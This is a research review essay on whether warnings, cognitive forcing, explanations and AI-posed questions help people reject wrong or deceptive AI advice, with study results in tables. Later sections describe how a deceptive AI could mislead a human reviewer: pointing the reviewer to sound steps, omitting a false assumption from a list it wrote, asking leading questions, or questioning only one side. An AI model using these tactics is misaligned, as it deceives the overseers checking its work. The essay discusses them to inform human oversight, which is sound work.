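*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three cases and then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The warning failed, but the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to find. The trial is therefore evidence about how willing students are to take advice, not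 about how well they can tell good advice from bad.

Vague warnings may also add little to what people already know. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), most survey respondents knew that AI makes errors. They disliked phrases like "AI can make mistakes" and preferred advice to verify the results. A message that people like may still have no effect, but the experiment by Bo and colleagues offers some evidence that asking people to verify can work.

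Their participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answers first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw advice in which red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been less certain of when writing. A third group received an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer. On the LSAT questions, when people and the AI disagreed, the results were:

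| Advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The d' and c values follow from the rates that Bo and colleagues report. Only the disclaimer led people to reject wrong advice more often without using correct advice less often. With the other two changes, people rejected wrong advice slightly more often but also seemed to use correct advice less often, although those decreases were not statistically significant.

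The disclaimer result is promising but uncertain. The increase in use of correct advice could easily be due to chance, and the increase in rejection of wrong advice was borderline significant. The appropriate reliance ratio, which compares how often people followed correct advice with how often they followed wrong advice, improved significantly, but this was the only significant result among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks. The LSAT part also used only two questions.

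The disclaimer did not clearly help with the jars. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate. By that measure, use of helpful advice fell from 80% to 74% and rejection of unhelpful advice rose from 39% to 47%, but neither change was significant. This may be because the photographs hid many of the beans, which made the advice harder to check than on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer.

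### Labels and warnings about persuasion

Readers can learn from a label that AI wrote a text, but not whether the text's argument is sound. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model wrote the message, some read that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label.

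The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. But attitudes changed about as much among people who saw that label as among those who saw no label (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or how willing they were to share them.

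Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so ignoring the label was not necessarily a mistake. Calling the AI an expert may also have offset some distrust. Other experiments have found larger effects from labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes, however, that disclosure tends to change how people rate AI content more than what they select or share. Any loss of trust may also extend to true content. Gallegos and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true.

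A warning can also identify the technique behind a message. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested popups about microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to personal characteristics. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, each person rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched the person's openness to experience, a personality trait, and five of those ten came with a popup. In the later two studies, the popup said that the advertisement seemed written to appeal to the reader, probably because of microtargeting.

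On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, the popup lowered ratings by 0.03 points in each of the first two studies and by 0.06 in the last. Carrella and colleagues conclude that it had practically no effect, and suggest that some people may have taken it as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. However, they treated any change smaller than about 0.13 points as negligible, while the advantage of targeted advertisements was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. By their estimates, the popup removed between 12% and 37% of that advantage, so it may have reduced the advantage a little but clearly didn't eliminate it. The studies also relied on people's own ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, and did not measure whether anyone's political views changed.

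A more recent result is much more favourable to warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. This warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

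The 48% estimate averages the percentage reductions across topics and experiments. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead, the warning lowered attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning moved by about 8 points on average, so the reduction would be closer to a quarter than a half. The warning clearly worked, but the size of its effect is less certain.

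Orchinik and Rand warned people that the chatbot might be leaving out the other side. Unlike an AI label, this gave people a reason to doubt the argument. They could act on it without finding a specific error, by giving a one-sided argument less weight. The warning did not detectably reduce people's general trust in AI. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, and the political questions had no agreed right answers. The experiments did not test whether the same warning would also make people resist a chatbot that was correcting a false belief.

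## Making the judge think before accepting the AI's answer

Rewards and reminders let judges accept an AI's answer without checking it. Cognitive forcing requires them to do something before they can accept it. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted it to AI advice.

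Suppose an AI examines a photograph of a meal, names the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggests a replacement. In the answer-first version of cognitive forcing, the judge first chooses an ingredient from the photograph alone. The judge then sees the AI's choice and reasons, and can keep or change the first answer. A judge who disagrees with the AI has a reason to read its explanation closely.

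Designers can also delay the AI's answer. The judge sees a message that the AI is processing the image, and the answer appears 30 seconds later. Ideally, the judge forms a guess in the meantime and then tests the explanation against it. Another option is to show the answer only when the judge clicks a button. People may read advice more carefully if they asked for it, and people who are sure of their own answer may never ask. A partial explanation gives the AI's answer at once but leaves out some of the reasoning, so the judge has to work out the rest.

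Only the answer-first version guarantees that the judge produces an answer. In the others, the judge can spend the 30 seconds on something else, click the button immediately or ignore the gap in the explanation. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the AI was available only on request, and people who consulted it still followed most of its wrong answers.

In experiments by Danry and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, wrong AI advice swayed people even though they had given their own answers before seeing it. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

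### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the answer-first, waiting and on-request versions on 199 people in the United States. For each meal, participants chose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with, each from about ten options. The replacement had to be low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave the right ingredient on nine of every twelve questions. On the other three, it named the ingredient with the second most carbohydrate instead of the one with the most. Participants could in principle notice the mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

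Some participants used one of the three forcing procedures. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about how confident the AI was, and others had no AI. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
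| Correct when the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think before accepting the AI's answer reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they found the right ingredient three times as often, but they still did much worse than people without an AI. The three forcing procedures gave similar results, so some people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion probably chose the right ingredient and then switched when they saw it.

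Acceptance of correct advice also seems to have fallen. The third row of the table, which follows from the others, implies a drop of about five points. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes the experiment as having reduced reliance on correct advice. This drop was much smaller than the drop in overreliance, so people did become more selective. If the choice is treated as simply accepting or rejecting the AI's ingredient, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and c moved from about −0.5 to −0.2.

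Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the small loss on correct advice cancelled most of the gain on wrong advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. With gains and losses of this size, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Anyone who had accepted every suggestion would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than either group with an AI did.

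Participants also had to choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, participants with forcing got both choices right 9% of the time, compared with 3% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately and 18% for those who had no AI. Forcing helped people notice that something was wrong more than it helped them find the complete answer.

### Who benefits, and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked and trusted the most helpful designs least. The averages support this only weakly. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. People also did not find the task harder with forcing. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong.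 This correlation could also mean that people who trust an AI more follow more of its mistakes, whatever the design.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants at the median by need for cognition, which they measured with four questions about enjoying mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
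| High need for cognition: followed the AI | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the AI | 50% | 37% |

Buçinca and colleagues say that cognitive forcing helped people high in need for cognition more. In that half of participants, it significantly reduced how often they followed the AI and raised the share of meals on which they got both choices right from 2% to 11%. Neither change was significant in the other half. But a significant result in only one half doesn't show that the effects differ, and both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

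People who enjoyed thinking (those high in "need for cognition") also followed wrong suggestions more often than the others, with or without forcing. The others made more mistakes of their own, so they agreed with the AI's mistakes less often. Only the people who enjoyed thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter procedures might suit people less inclined to think hard, since they did not seem to mind the forcing designs.

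Other evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier findings that people with a high need for cognition gain more from forcing and from explanations without a recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to change how much explanations helped with difficult mazes, but found no such effect. So a reviewer's personality is at best a rough guide to which defence will work.

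### Later tests of forcing

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

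*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but less than showing the complete solution did. This makes more sense if people used the explanations to check the answer, and a complete one made checking easier. If partial explanations helped by making people fill in the gaps, the complete solution should have done worse, since it leaves no gaps. A drop in overreliance alone doesn't show whether people also rejected more correct suggestions.

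Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer AI output. They gave 214 participants an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, including analysing almost a thousand words of product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or inappropriate step, which carried over into the draft. Participants read the plan and draft, completed a forcing exercise and then wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

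One group of participants picked a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it, choosing from a list or writing their own. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. In separate interviews, one person had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked for an assumption, they went back to the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that wasn't in the source material.

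Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but its only significant advantage was over the exercise about changing a step. Neither exercise, nor the two together, differed significantly from the control group. There was no sign that the exercises made people reject more good drafts. The control group wrongly found fault most often, though the differences were not significant.

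The unadjusted figures put the assumptions exercise first, but the paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, puts accuracy at 33% with the exercise and 52% in the control group. It reverses the order of all four groups, as well as the finding that people did worse on drafts with errors. The researchers may have accidentally counted wrong judgments as right in this analysis. If so, correcting it would support the exercise, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

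Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not say whether the procedures changed how often people accepted correct recommendations.

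This kind of bias may be harder to notice than an overlooked ingredient. If an AI overestimates the danger from one group of patients, each recommendation can look plausible. The pattern may appear only across many cases, so thinking longer about one patient wouldn't reveal it.

Removing the AI's recommendation may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. But this result only shows that people resisted bad advice, and they might also make less use of good advice if it came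 as flags.

Forcing people to think can also backfire if it interrupts them too often. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found it may worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no detectable benefit from making people write a reply to each warning during live conversations with a manipulative chatbot.

### The cost of checking an answer

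Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether to accept the AI's answer, check it or solve the problem themselves. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. If checking takes as much work as solving the problem, an explanation saves little effort, and people may as well accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving.

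Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people who saw the route only had to follow it and check for a wall.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance on 10×10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It didn't clearly reduce overreliance on 25×25 mazes either, although following a line is surely easier than solving a maze of that size. It did clearly reduce overreliance on 50×50 mazes. Making checking somewhat easier than solving may therefore not be enough, though the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit on the 25×25 mazes.

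A route written out as "left, up, right" and so on was much harder to check. On medium and large mazes, people were more likely to follow wrong answers with it than with a highlighted route, and it was no better than giving no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, which made the errors obvious, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer.

People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, people put a higher financial value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

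The highlighted route does not seem to have made people much more likely to reject correct answers. It raised overall accuracy on the largest mazes. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so any loss of accuracy when it was right must have been less than a quarter of the gain when it was wrong. This is a better result than in the meal experiment, where people became more selective but hardly more accurate overall.

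The effort of checking may also be why explanations helped people reject wrong answers to LSAT questions but not to the entrance-exam problems, where the reasoning was much harder to check.

Forcing has a different effect on the time and effort needed to check the AI's answer. Someone who has to answer first has already done much of the work, so comparing the two answers takes little extra effort. During a compulsory wait, people can think without losing any more time.

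The maze studies tested explanations under favourable conditions. Participants first practised with the AI and learned which of its answers had been wrong, so they could see what a mistake looked like. The AI's wrong answers also always came with a visible flaw. A deceptive argument may not have one, as in the explanation about Biden and the troops in Poland, where the error was in the premise.

### Checking a long technical argument

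None of these experiments used a long technical argument, but the time needed to check one suggests what might happen. Suppose an AI argues in 60 steps that a bridge design is safe, and an engineer needs five minutes to check each step, or five hours in total. Suppose also that the AI's arguments are sound 95% of the time, a bad one contains a single false step, and the engineer recognises a false step half the time. By the formula in the previous section, a full check is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than 200 hours of the engineer's work.

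Checking twelve steps at random takes an hour and has a one in five chance of including the false step, which gives a one in ten chance of revealing the error. The threshold is still 200 hours, because the time and the chance of finding the error fall by the same proportion. If the engineer knew that any error had to be in a particular six steps, checking them would take half an hour and be as likely to reveal it as a full check, so the threshold would fall to 20 hours.

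For a bridge, a thorough check could be well worth requiring even if it takes 200 hours. But an engineer with a deadline may not fully weigh the harm from a collapse when deciding whether to check step 43. Knowing where to look reduces the effort much more than being told to think, just as a line through a wall helped people in the maze studies more than a list of directions. An honest AI could help by pointing out its least certain steps, but a deceptive one could direct the engineer to six sound steps instead.

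The procedures from the meal experiment don't transfer easily to this task. Solving the whole problem first might take the engineer weeks and would remove most of the benefit of using an AI. A 30-second delay is trivial compared with five hours of checking. Having to request the argument makes little difference to someone whose job is to review it. Leaving out some of the argument's steps makes checking harder and gives a deceptive AI somewhere to hide a false one.

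It might be more practical for the engineer to do only part of the work before reading the AI's argument. They could estimate the maximum load on one part of the bridge or write down what would have to be true for the design to be safe. If the AI's figure or assumptions differed, the engineer would know where to start checking. This could reveal an error without a full check, but only if the engineer knew enough to make a useful comparison and the error affected the figure or assumptions they compared.

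The assumptions exercise by Ghosh and colleagues could also work for long arguments, since people can do it one step at a time. It is better suited to finding false premises than invalid inferences. In their experiment, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that participants could choose from. If the AI that wrote a deceptive argument also wrote the list, it could leave out the false assumption, so the reviewer or an independent system should write it.

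## AI that asks questions instead of stating conclusions

An independent system that finds a doubtful assumption in an argument still has to get the judge to take the problem seriously. It can call the argument invalid, explain why, or ask about the assumption and let the judge decide. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) proposed the last option, which they call AI-framed questioning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes such questions from clarifying questions, which a chatbot asks to find out what the user wants before it answers.

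One argument from their experiment, as Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* describes it, is that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike, a shooting game. An AI could present the same analysis of this argument in three forms:

| Form | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Verdict | This argument is invalid. |
| Verdict with reasons | This argument is invalid, because one aggressive player doesn't show that violent games make players aggressive in general. |
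| Question | If one person who played a violent game was aggressive, does it follow that anyone who plays one will be? |

If an AI gives only its verdict on an argument, a judge can accept or reject that verdict without looking at the argument again. If the AI gives its reasons, the judge learns what the problem is, but the AI has already assessed it, so the judge can simply agree. If the AI asks a question about the same problem, the judge is left to work out whether it is serious.

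The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument helps explain why this might work. It divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for the claim, and a warrant, which is the assumption that connects the two. Here the claim is that violent games cause aggression, the grounds are the stabbing, and the warrant is that one player's behaviour shows what games do to players in general. The warrant is unstated, so a reader can easily accept it without noticing. The question makes the reader think about it.

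The wording of the question matters, though, because a cause doesn't have to affect everyone. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never get it. Similarly, violent games might make some players more aggressive even if the judge correctly answers no to the question in the table. A better question would be whether the player would have attacked someone after losing at a non-violent game.

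People can answer a question meant to expose a fallacy and still believe the fallacy. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who thinks a politician is unfit for office because of a friend's scandals. A tutor asks for a case where the friend's actions harmed the politician's performance. The student replies that the politician's own problems came to light after the friend's scandals. The timing doesn't show that the friend caused those problems, but the tutor needs another question to bring that out.

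Shi and colleagues built a tutoring chatbot, LFTutor, that uses Toulmin's model of argument to choose its next move. If the student's reply lacks evidence, LFTutor asks for some. If the reply has evidence but no clear link to the claim, it challenges the hidden assumption. If the argument is complete but flawed, it argues back. Ordinary language models seem to need this structure. In a pilot study, GPT-4o never explicitly challenged the student in 53% of simulated conversations. Twenty people rated LFTutor above ordinary models, but their ratings don't show whether they became better at rejecting fallacies.

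### The experiment on divisive statements

Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements about socially divisive topics were logically valid. They compared three conditions: no feedback, an AI that gave its assessment with a causal explanation, and an AI that asked questions instead. The AI was always correct. People recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often with questions than with explanations or no feedback.

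Business Digest reports that about half of participants accepted the video-game argument when they read it as a statement, while 70% spotted the fallacy when the AI asked about it. These figures are secondhand and apparently rounded, but they roughly indicate how large the benefit might be.

Danry and colleagues claim that people improved at judging flawed statements, but whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad also depends on how they judged valid ones. Suppose that questions reduced acceptance of flawed statements from 50% to 30%, in line with the figures for the video-game argument. If people accepted 80% of valid statements both with and without questions, d' would rise from 0.84 to 1.37, a large improvement. But if questions also reduced acceptance of valid statements from 80% to about 62%, d' would not change, and the questions would only have made people more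 sceptical.

The researchers' MIT Media Lab project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that questions made people want more information before making up their minds. This is useful if the information exists and they then look for it. It could also reflect general doubt, particularly if people wanted more information about valid statements too.

The result is also harder to interpret because the AI was always correct. Anyone who adopted all of its assessments would have scored perfectly, so the people who saw explanations must have relied on it too little, rejecting some correct assessments. On a divisive topic, people may dislike being told that an argument for their own side is bad, and a question may seem less like an attack. The experiment therefore supports using questions to help an accurate, honest checker persuade people that someone else's argument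 is flawed, but it doesn't show that questions protect people from an AI that is wrong.

A less accurate AI could ask a question that casts doubt on a sound inference, or ask about a harmless part of a bad argument. This might do less damage than a wrong verdict, because the judge can answer "yes, it does follow" and move on. The experiment on mental health emergencies in the previous section offers some indirect support, because a biased AI swayed people's decisions when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged features of the case.

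But judges may treat the question as a verdict. People seldom ask "does it follow?" about something that obviously does, so the judge may guess that the AI thinks the answer is no. A misguided question could then do as much harm as a wrong verdict. To test this, researchers would have to use the same form of question for valid and flawed arguments and include some misguided questions.

Another item shows how a good question about an inference can leave a false premise unchallenged. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces a statement that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. It doesn't, but the premise is also false. Parliament passed the bill as the Equality Act 2010, which was still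 in force during the experiment. Because the AI asked as if the bill had failed, a judge could correctly reject the inference and still come away with a false belief about the law.

Some other evidence suggests that prompting people to reason can help. In *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection* (Kutepova and Al-Khatib, 2025), people detected fallacies better with a chatbot that gave hints and clarifications than on their own. However, the study compared the chatbot only with no help, so it doesn't show whether hints work better than verdicts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found only a correlation between guided questions from an AI and better unaided detection of fake news. Some tools, such as the browser extension *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), combine questions with marks on suspected fallacies.

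### Ten kinds of reflective question

Asking whether a conclusion follows is only one way to make people examine an argument. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes ten kinds of question for people who use decision-support systems, such as software that recommends a treatment. The taxonomy combines a classification of Socratic questions, which teachers use to make students examine their own reasoning, with more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI systems.

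Suppose a system recommends surgery for a patient with chronic back pain. The ten kinds of question might look like this:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When was the patient's last operation, and on which part of the spine? |
| Relevance of data | How much does the patient's age matter in this case? |
| Dataset | Did the system learn from enough patients like this one? |
| Causal structure | Does the need for surgery follow from these symptoms? |
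| Alternatives | Could physiotherapy work as well? |
| The clinician's assumptions | What treatment did you expect before you saw the recommendation? |
| Preferences of those affected | Would the patient rather avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | What could go wrong after the operation, and who would deal with it? |
| Possible changes | Could the patient stop smoking first, to improve the chance of success? |
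| Model behaviour | Would the system still recommend surgery if the patient were five years older? |

Danry and colleagues tested questions like the one about causal structure. Questions about case information can help readers find errors that this kind does not reveal. In the deceptive explanation about Biden in the first section, the conclusion followed from the premise, so asking whether it did would not have helped. Asking how the AI knew that Biden had never visited troops in Poland would have directed the reader to the false premise.

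Questions about alternatives can be useful even when the premises are true and the inference is reasonable. For example, surgery may offer the best chance of a full recovery, but the patient may care more about staying out of hospital. Questions about model behaviour can reveal that a recommendation depends on an arbitrary cutoff. If a system treats patients differently once they turn 50, a clinician may want to look again at its advice for a 48-year-old.

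An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher who commented on the taxonomy thought it covered the important kinds of question. They also pointed out that a system has trouble asking about information that isn't in its data. This is a serious limitation for judging arguments, because an important fact may be missing from both the argument and the data of the system that checks it. A general question, such as whether the clinician has considered all the relevant information, could still help, but it doesn't indicate where to look.

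Fischer and colleagues discussed the taxonomy with these two experts and three education researchers, but did not test whether any of the questions improve decisions. The taxonomy is a useful list of questions to ask, but there is no evidence yet about which ones catch errors.

### What clinicians thought of the questions

In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, the same group (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) tried some of these questions on specialists. They copied a decision-support system that clinicians already used for chronic low back pain, added five questions, and interviewed six spine clinicians about the new version.

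One question was whether a 47-year-old patient's age was relevant, since the system treats 50 as a warning threshold. Another was when an earlier operation was done and where on the spine. Two others were about the clinician's confidence and whether the prediction had changed their initial judgement. The last was whether the patient's expectation of recovery could be changed from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%.

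The clinicians generally didn't think the questions would help them much. They already considered some of the factors, such as earlier operations, and thought others, such as age, less important. But they said questions could remind them to check something when they were tired, or help less experienced colleagues understand how the system works. For example, the system lowers its prediction for surgery if the patient has had an earlier operation, but an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter.

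They wanted questions that fitted the case, raised something they wouldn't normally consider, and came at the right time. They also wanted to be able to answer the questions without too much effort and act on the answers. These demands are hard for an automatic system to meet, because the same question can be obvious to a specialist and impossible for a novice.

The interviews don't show whether the clinicians were right about the questions. A specialist who says a factor is part of their normal reasoning may still overlook it in a busy clinic. Researchers could test this with a trial that includes both correct and wrong recommendations.

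The question about expected recovery also encourages the clinician to treat a patient's optimism as a cause of recovery, although the system has only a statistical association. Patients who expect to recover may do better after surgery for many reasons, including that their condition is less severe. Persuading a pessimistic patient to be optimistic might then have little effect on the result.

Fischer and colleagues are also developing a way to generate questions automatically. Software estimates which facts about the patient contributed most to a recommendation, and a language model turns these into a question, such as why the clinician would choose a treatment despite the factors against it. A few of the generated questions mentioned things that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician might waste time looking for such a measurement, or assume the system had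 found something wrong with it.

A well-chosen question could help more with a long technical argument than it did in these short tasks. In the bridge example from the previous section, knowing which six of the 60 steps could contain the error made checking far more worthwhile. A question about the right step would narrow the search even more, but the engineer must be able to answer it. An engineer who can't tell whether the maximum load in step 12 follows from the assumptions in step 9 may learn more from an explanation.

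### Socratic dialogue and political opinions

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes the two largest experiments with a questioning AI, which did not measure accuracy. The experiments had 5,000 participants and ran on a platform for public debate, where an AI held a Socratic dialogue with people, asking them to put the arguments for their position into words. Washington, D.C. used the platform in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

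In the first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than writing a reflection, talking to an AI about managing emotions, or having an AI correct one's grammar. The second experiment compared the dialogue only with grammar correction, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID. Again, people with extreme views became more moderate. They also gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. A month later, the effects had lasted only in some cases.

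None of this shows that people became better at recognising false arguments. There is no agreed right answer on abortion policy, and a more moderate opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. On factual questions, someone who went from being certain to being unsure about every claim, true or false, would have become more moderate but worse at telling true claims from false ones.

An analysis of the conversations suggests that the dialogue worked by leading people to consider other points of view more. The quality of their arguments didn't explain the change in their opinions. A judge who considers more alternatives might well notice that an argument is one-sided. But noticing that a warrant doesn't hold requires better reasoning about the argument itself, and the dialogue doesn't seem to have worked by improving that reasoning.

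The dialogue mainly affected people who were less confident at the start, easily influenced by political leaders and rarely in contact with supporters of the other party. Afterwards, participants felt as much in control of their views as the comparison groups did. *Beyond argumentation* presents this as a sign that the AI preserved their autonomy, but we would expect the same result if people don't notice that questions are influencing them.

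A chatbot can also ask questions while openly trying to persuade. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested two chatbots that argued against people's political views. One argued firmly, while the other asked questions and accepted that people see things differently. People who received counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who chatted about something unrelated. The friendlier chatbot also made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them and more aware that their own knowledge might be limited. These effects are usually good, but they could make people easier to mislead if the chatbot's arguments were false. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the questions from those of the chatbot's more accepting manner.

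### Leading questions from a deceptive AI

The questions about the Equality Bill and the patient's expected recovery contained doubtful premises by accident, but a deceptive AI could include false premises on purpose. The judge may then think about the answer without examining the premise.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how such questions affect memory. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some participants then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot.

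The questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. Chan and colleagues had told the last chatbot to agree with participants. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, it called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. A control group went straight to the memory test. The share of the five misleading details that people falsely remembered was:

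| Questioning before the test | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey doubled the number of false memories, so misleading questions can create them without a conversation or a plain statement of the falsehood. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey. The chatbot that confirmed answers produced significantly more than both, but it also stated falsehoods and praised people for agreeing with them, so part of its effect came from ordinary false statements. A week later, false memories had become more common in the control group, which reduced the gap between that group and the confirming chatbot from about 26 points to 16.

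Unlike these witnesses, who couldn't watch the video again, someone judging a written argument can reread it and notice if a question misrepresents it. But they often can't check a premise about the outside world, and a leading question could then influence them much as it did the witnesses.

Suppose the AI that wrote the bridge argument asks the engineer, "Given that step 43 covers the strongest winds on record, does the safety margin in step 44 follow?" The engineer checks the calculation in step 44 and finds it correct. If the false claim is in step 43, the question has led a careful engineer to check the wrong step. It has also given the engineer the impression of having tested the argument, which a plain assurance that the design is safe would not have done.

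A deceptive AI could mislead readers using only fair questions, by questioning every argument on one side and none on the other. For example, the Newsmax headline in the first section was true, but the honest explanation for it was logically invalid. It would be reasonable to ask whether support for Trump proves that a network plans to expand, but the question might lead readers to reject a true headline. A reviewer could guard against this by having a separate system question both sides, or by asking the same questions about every argument.

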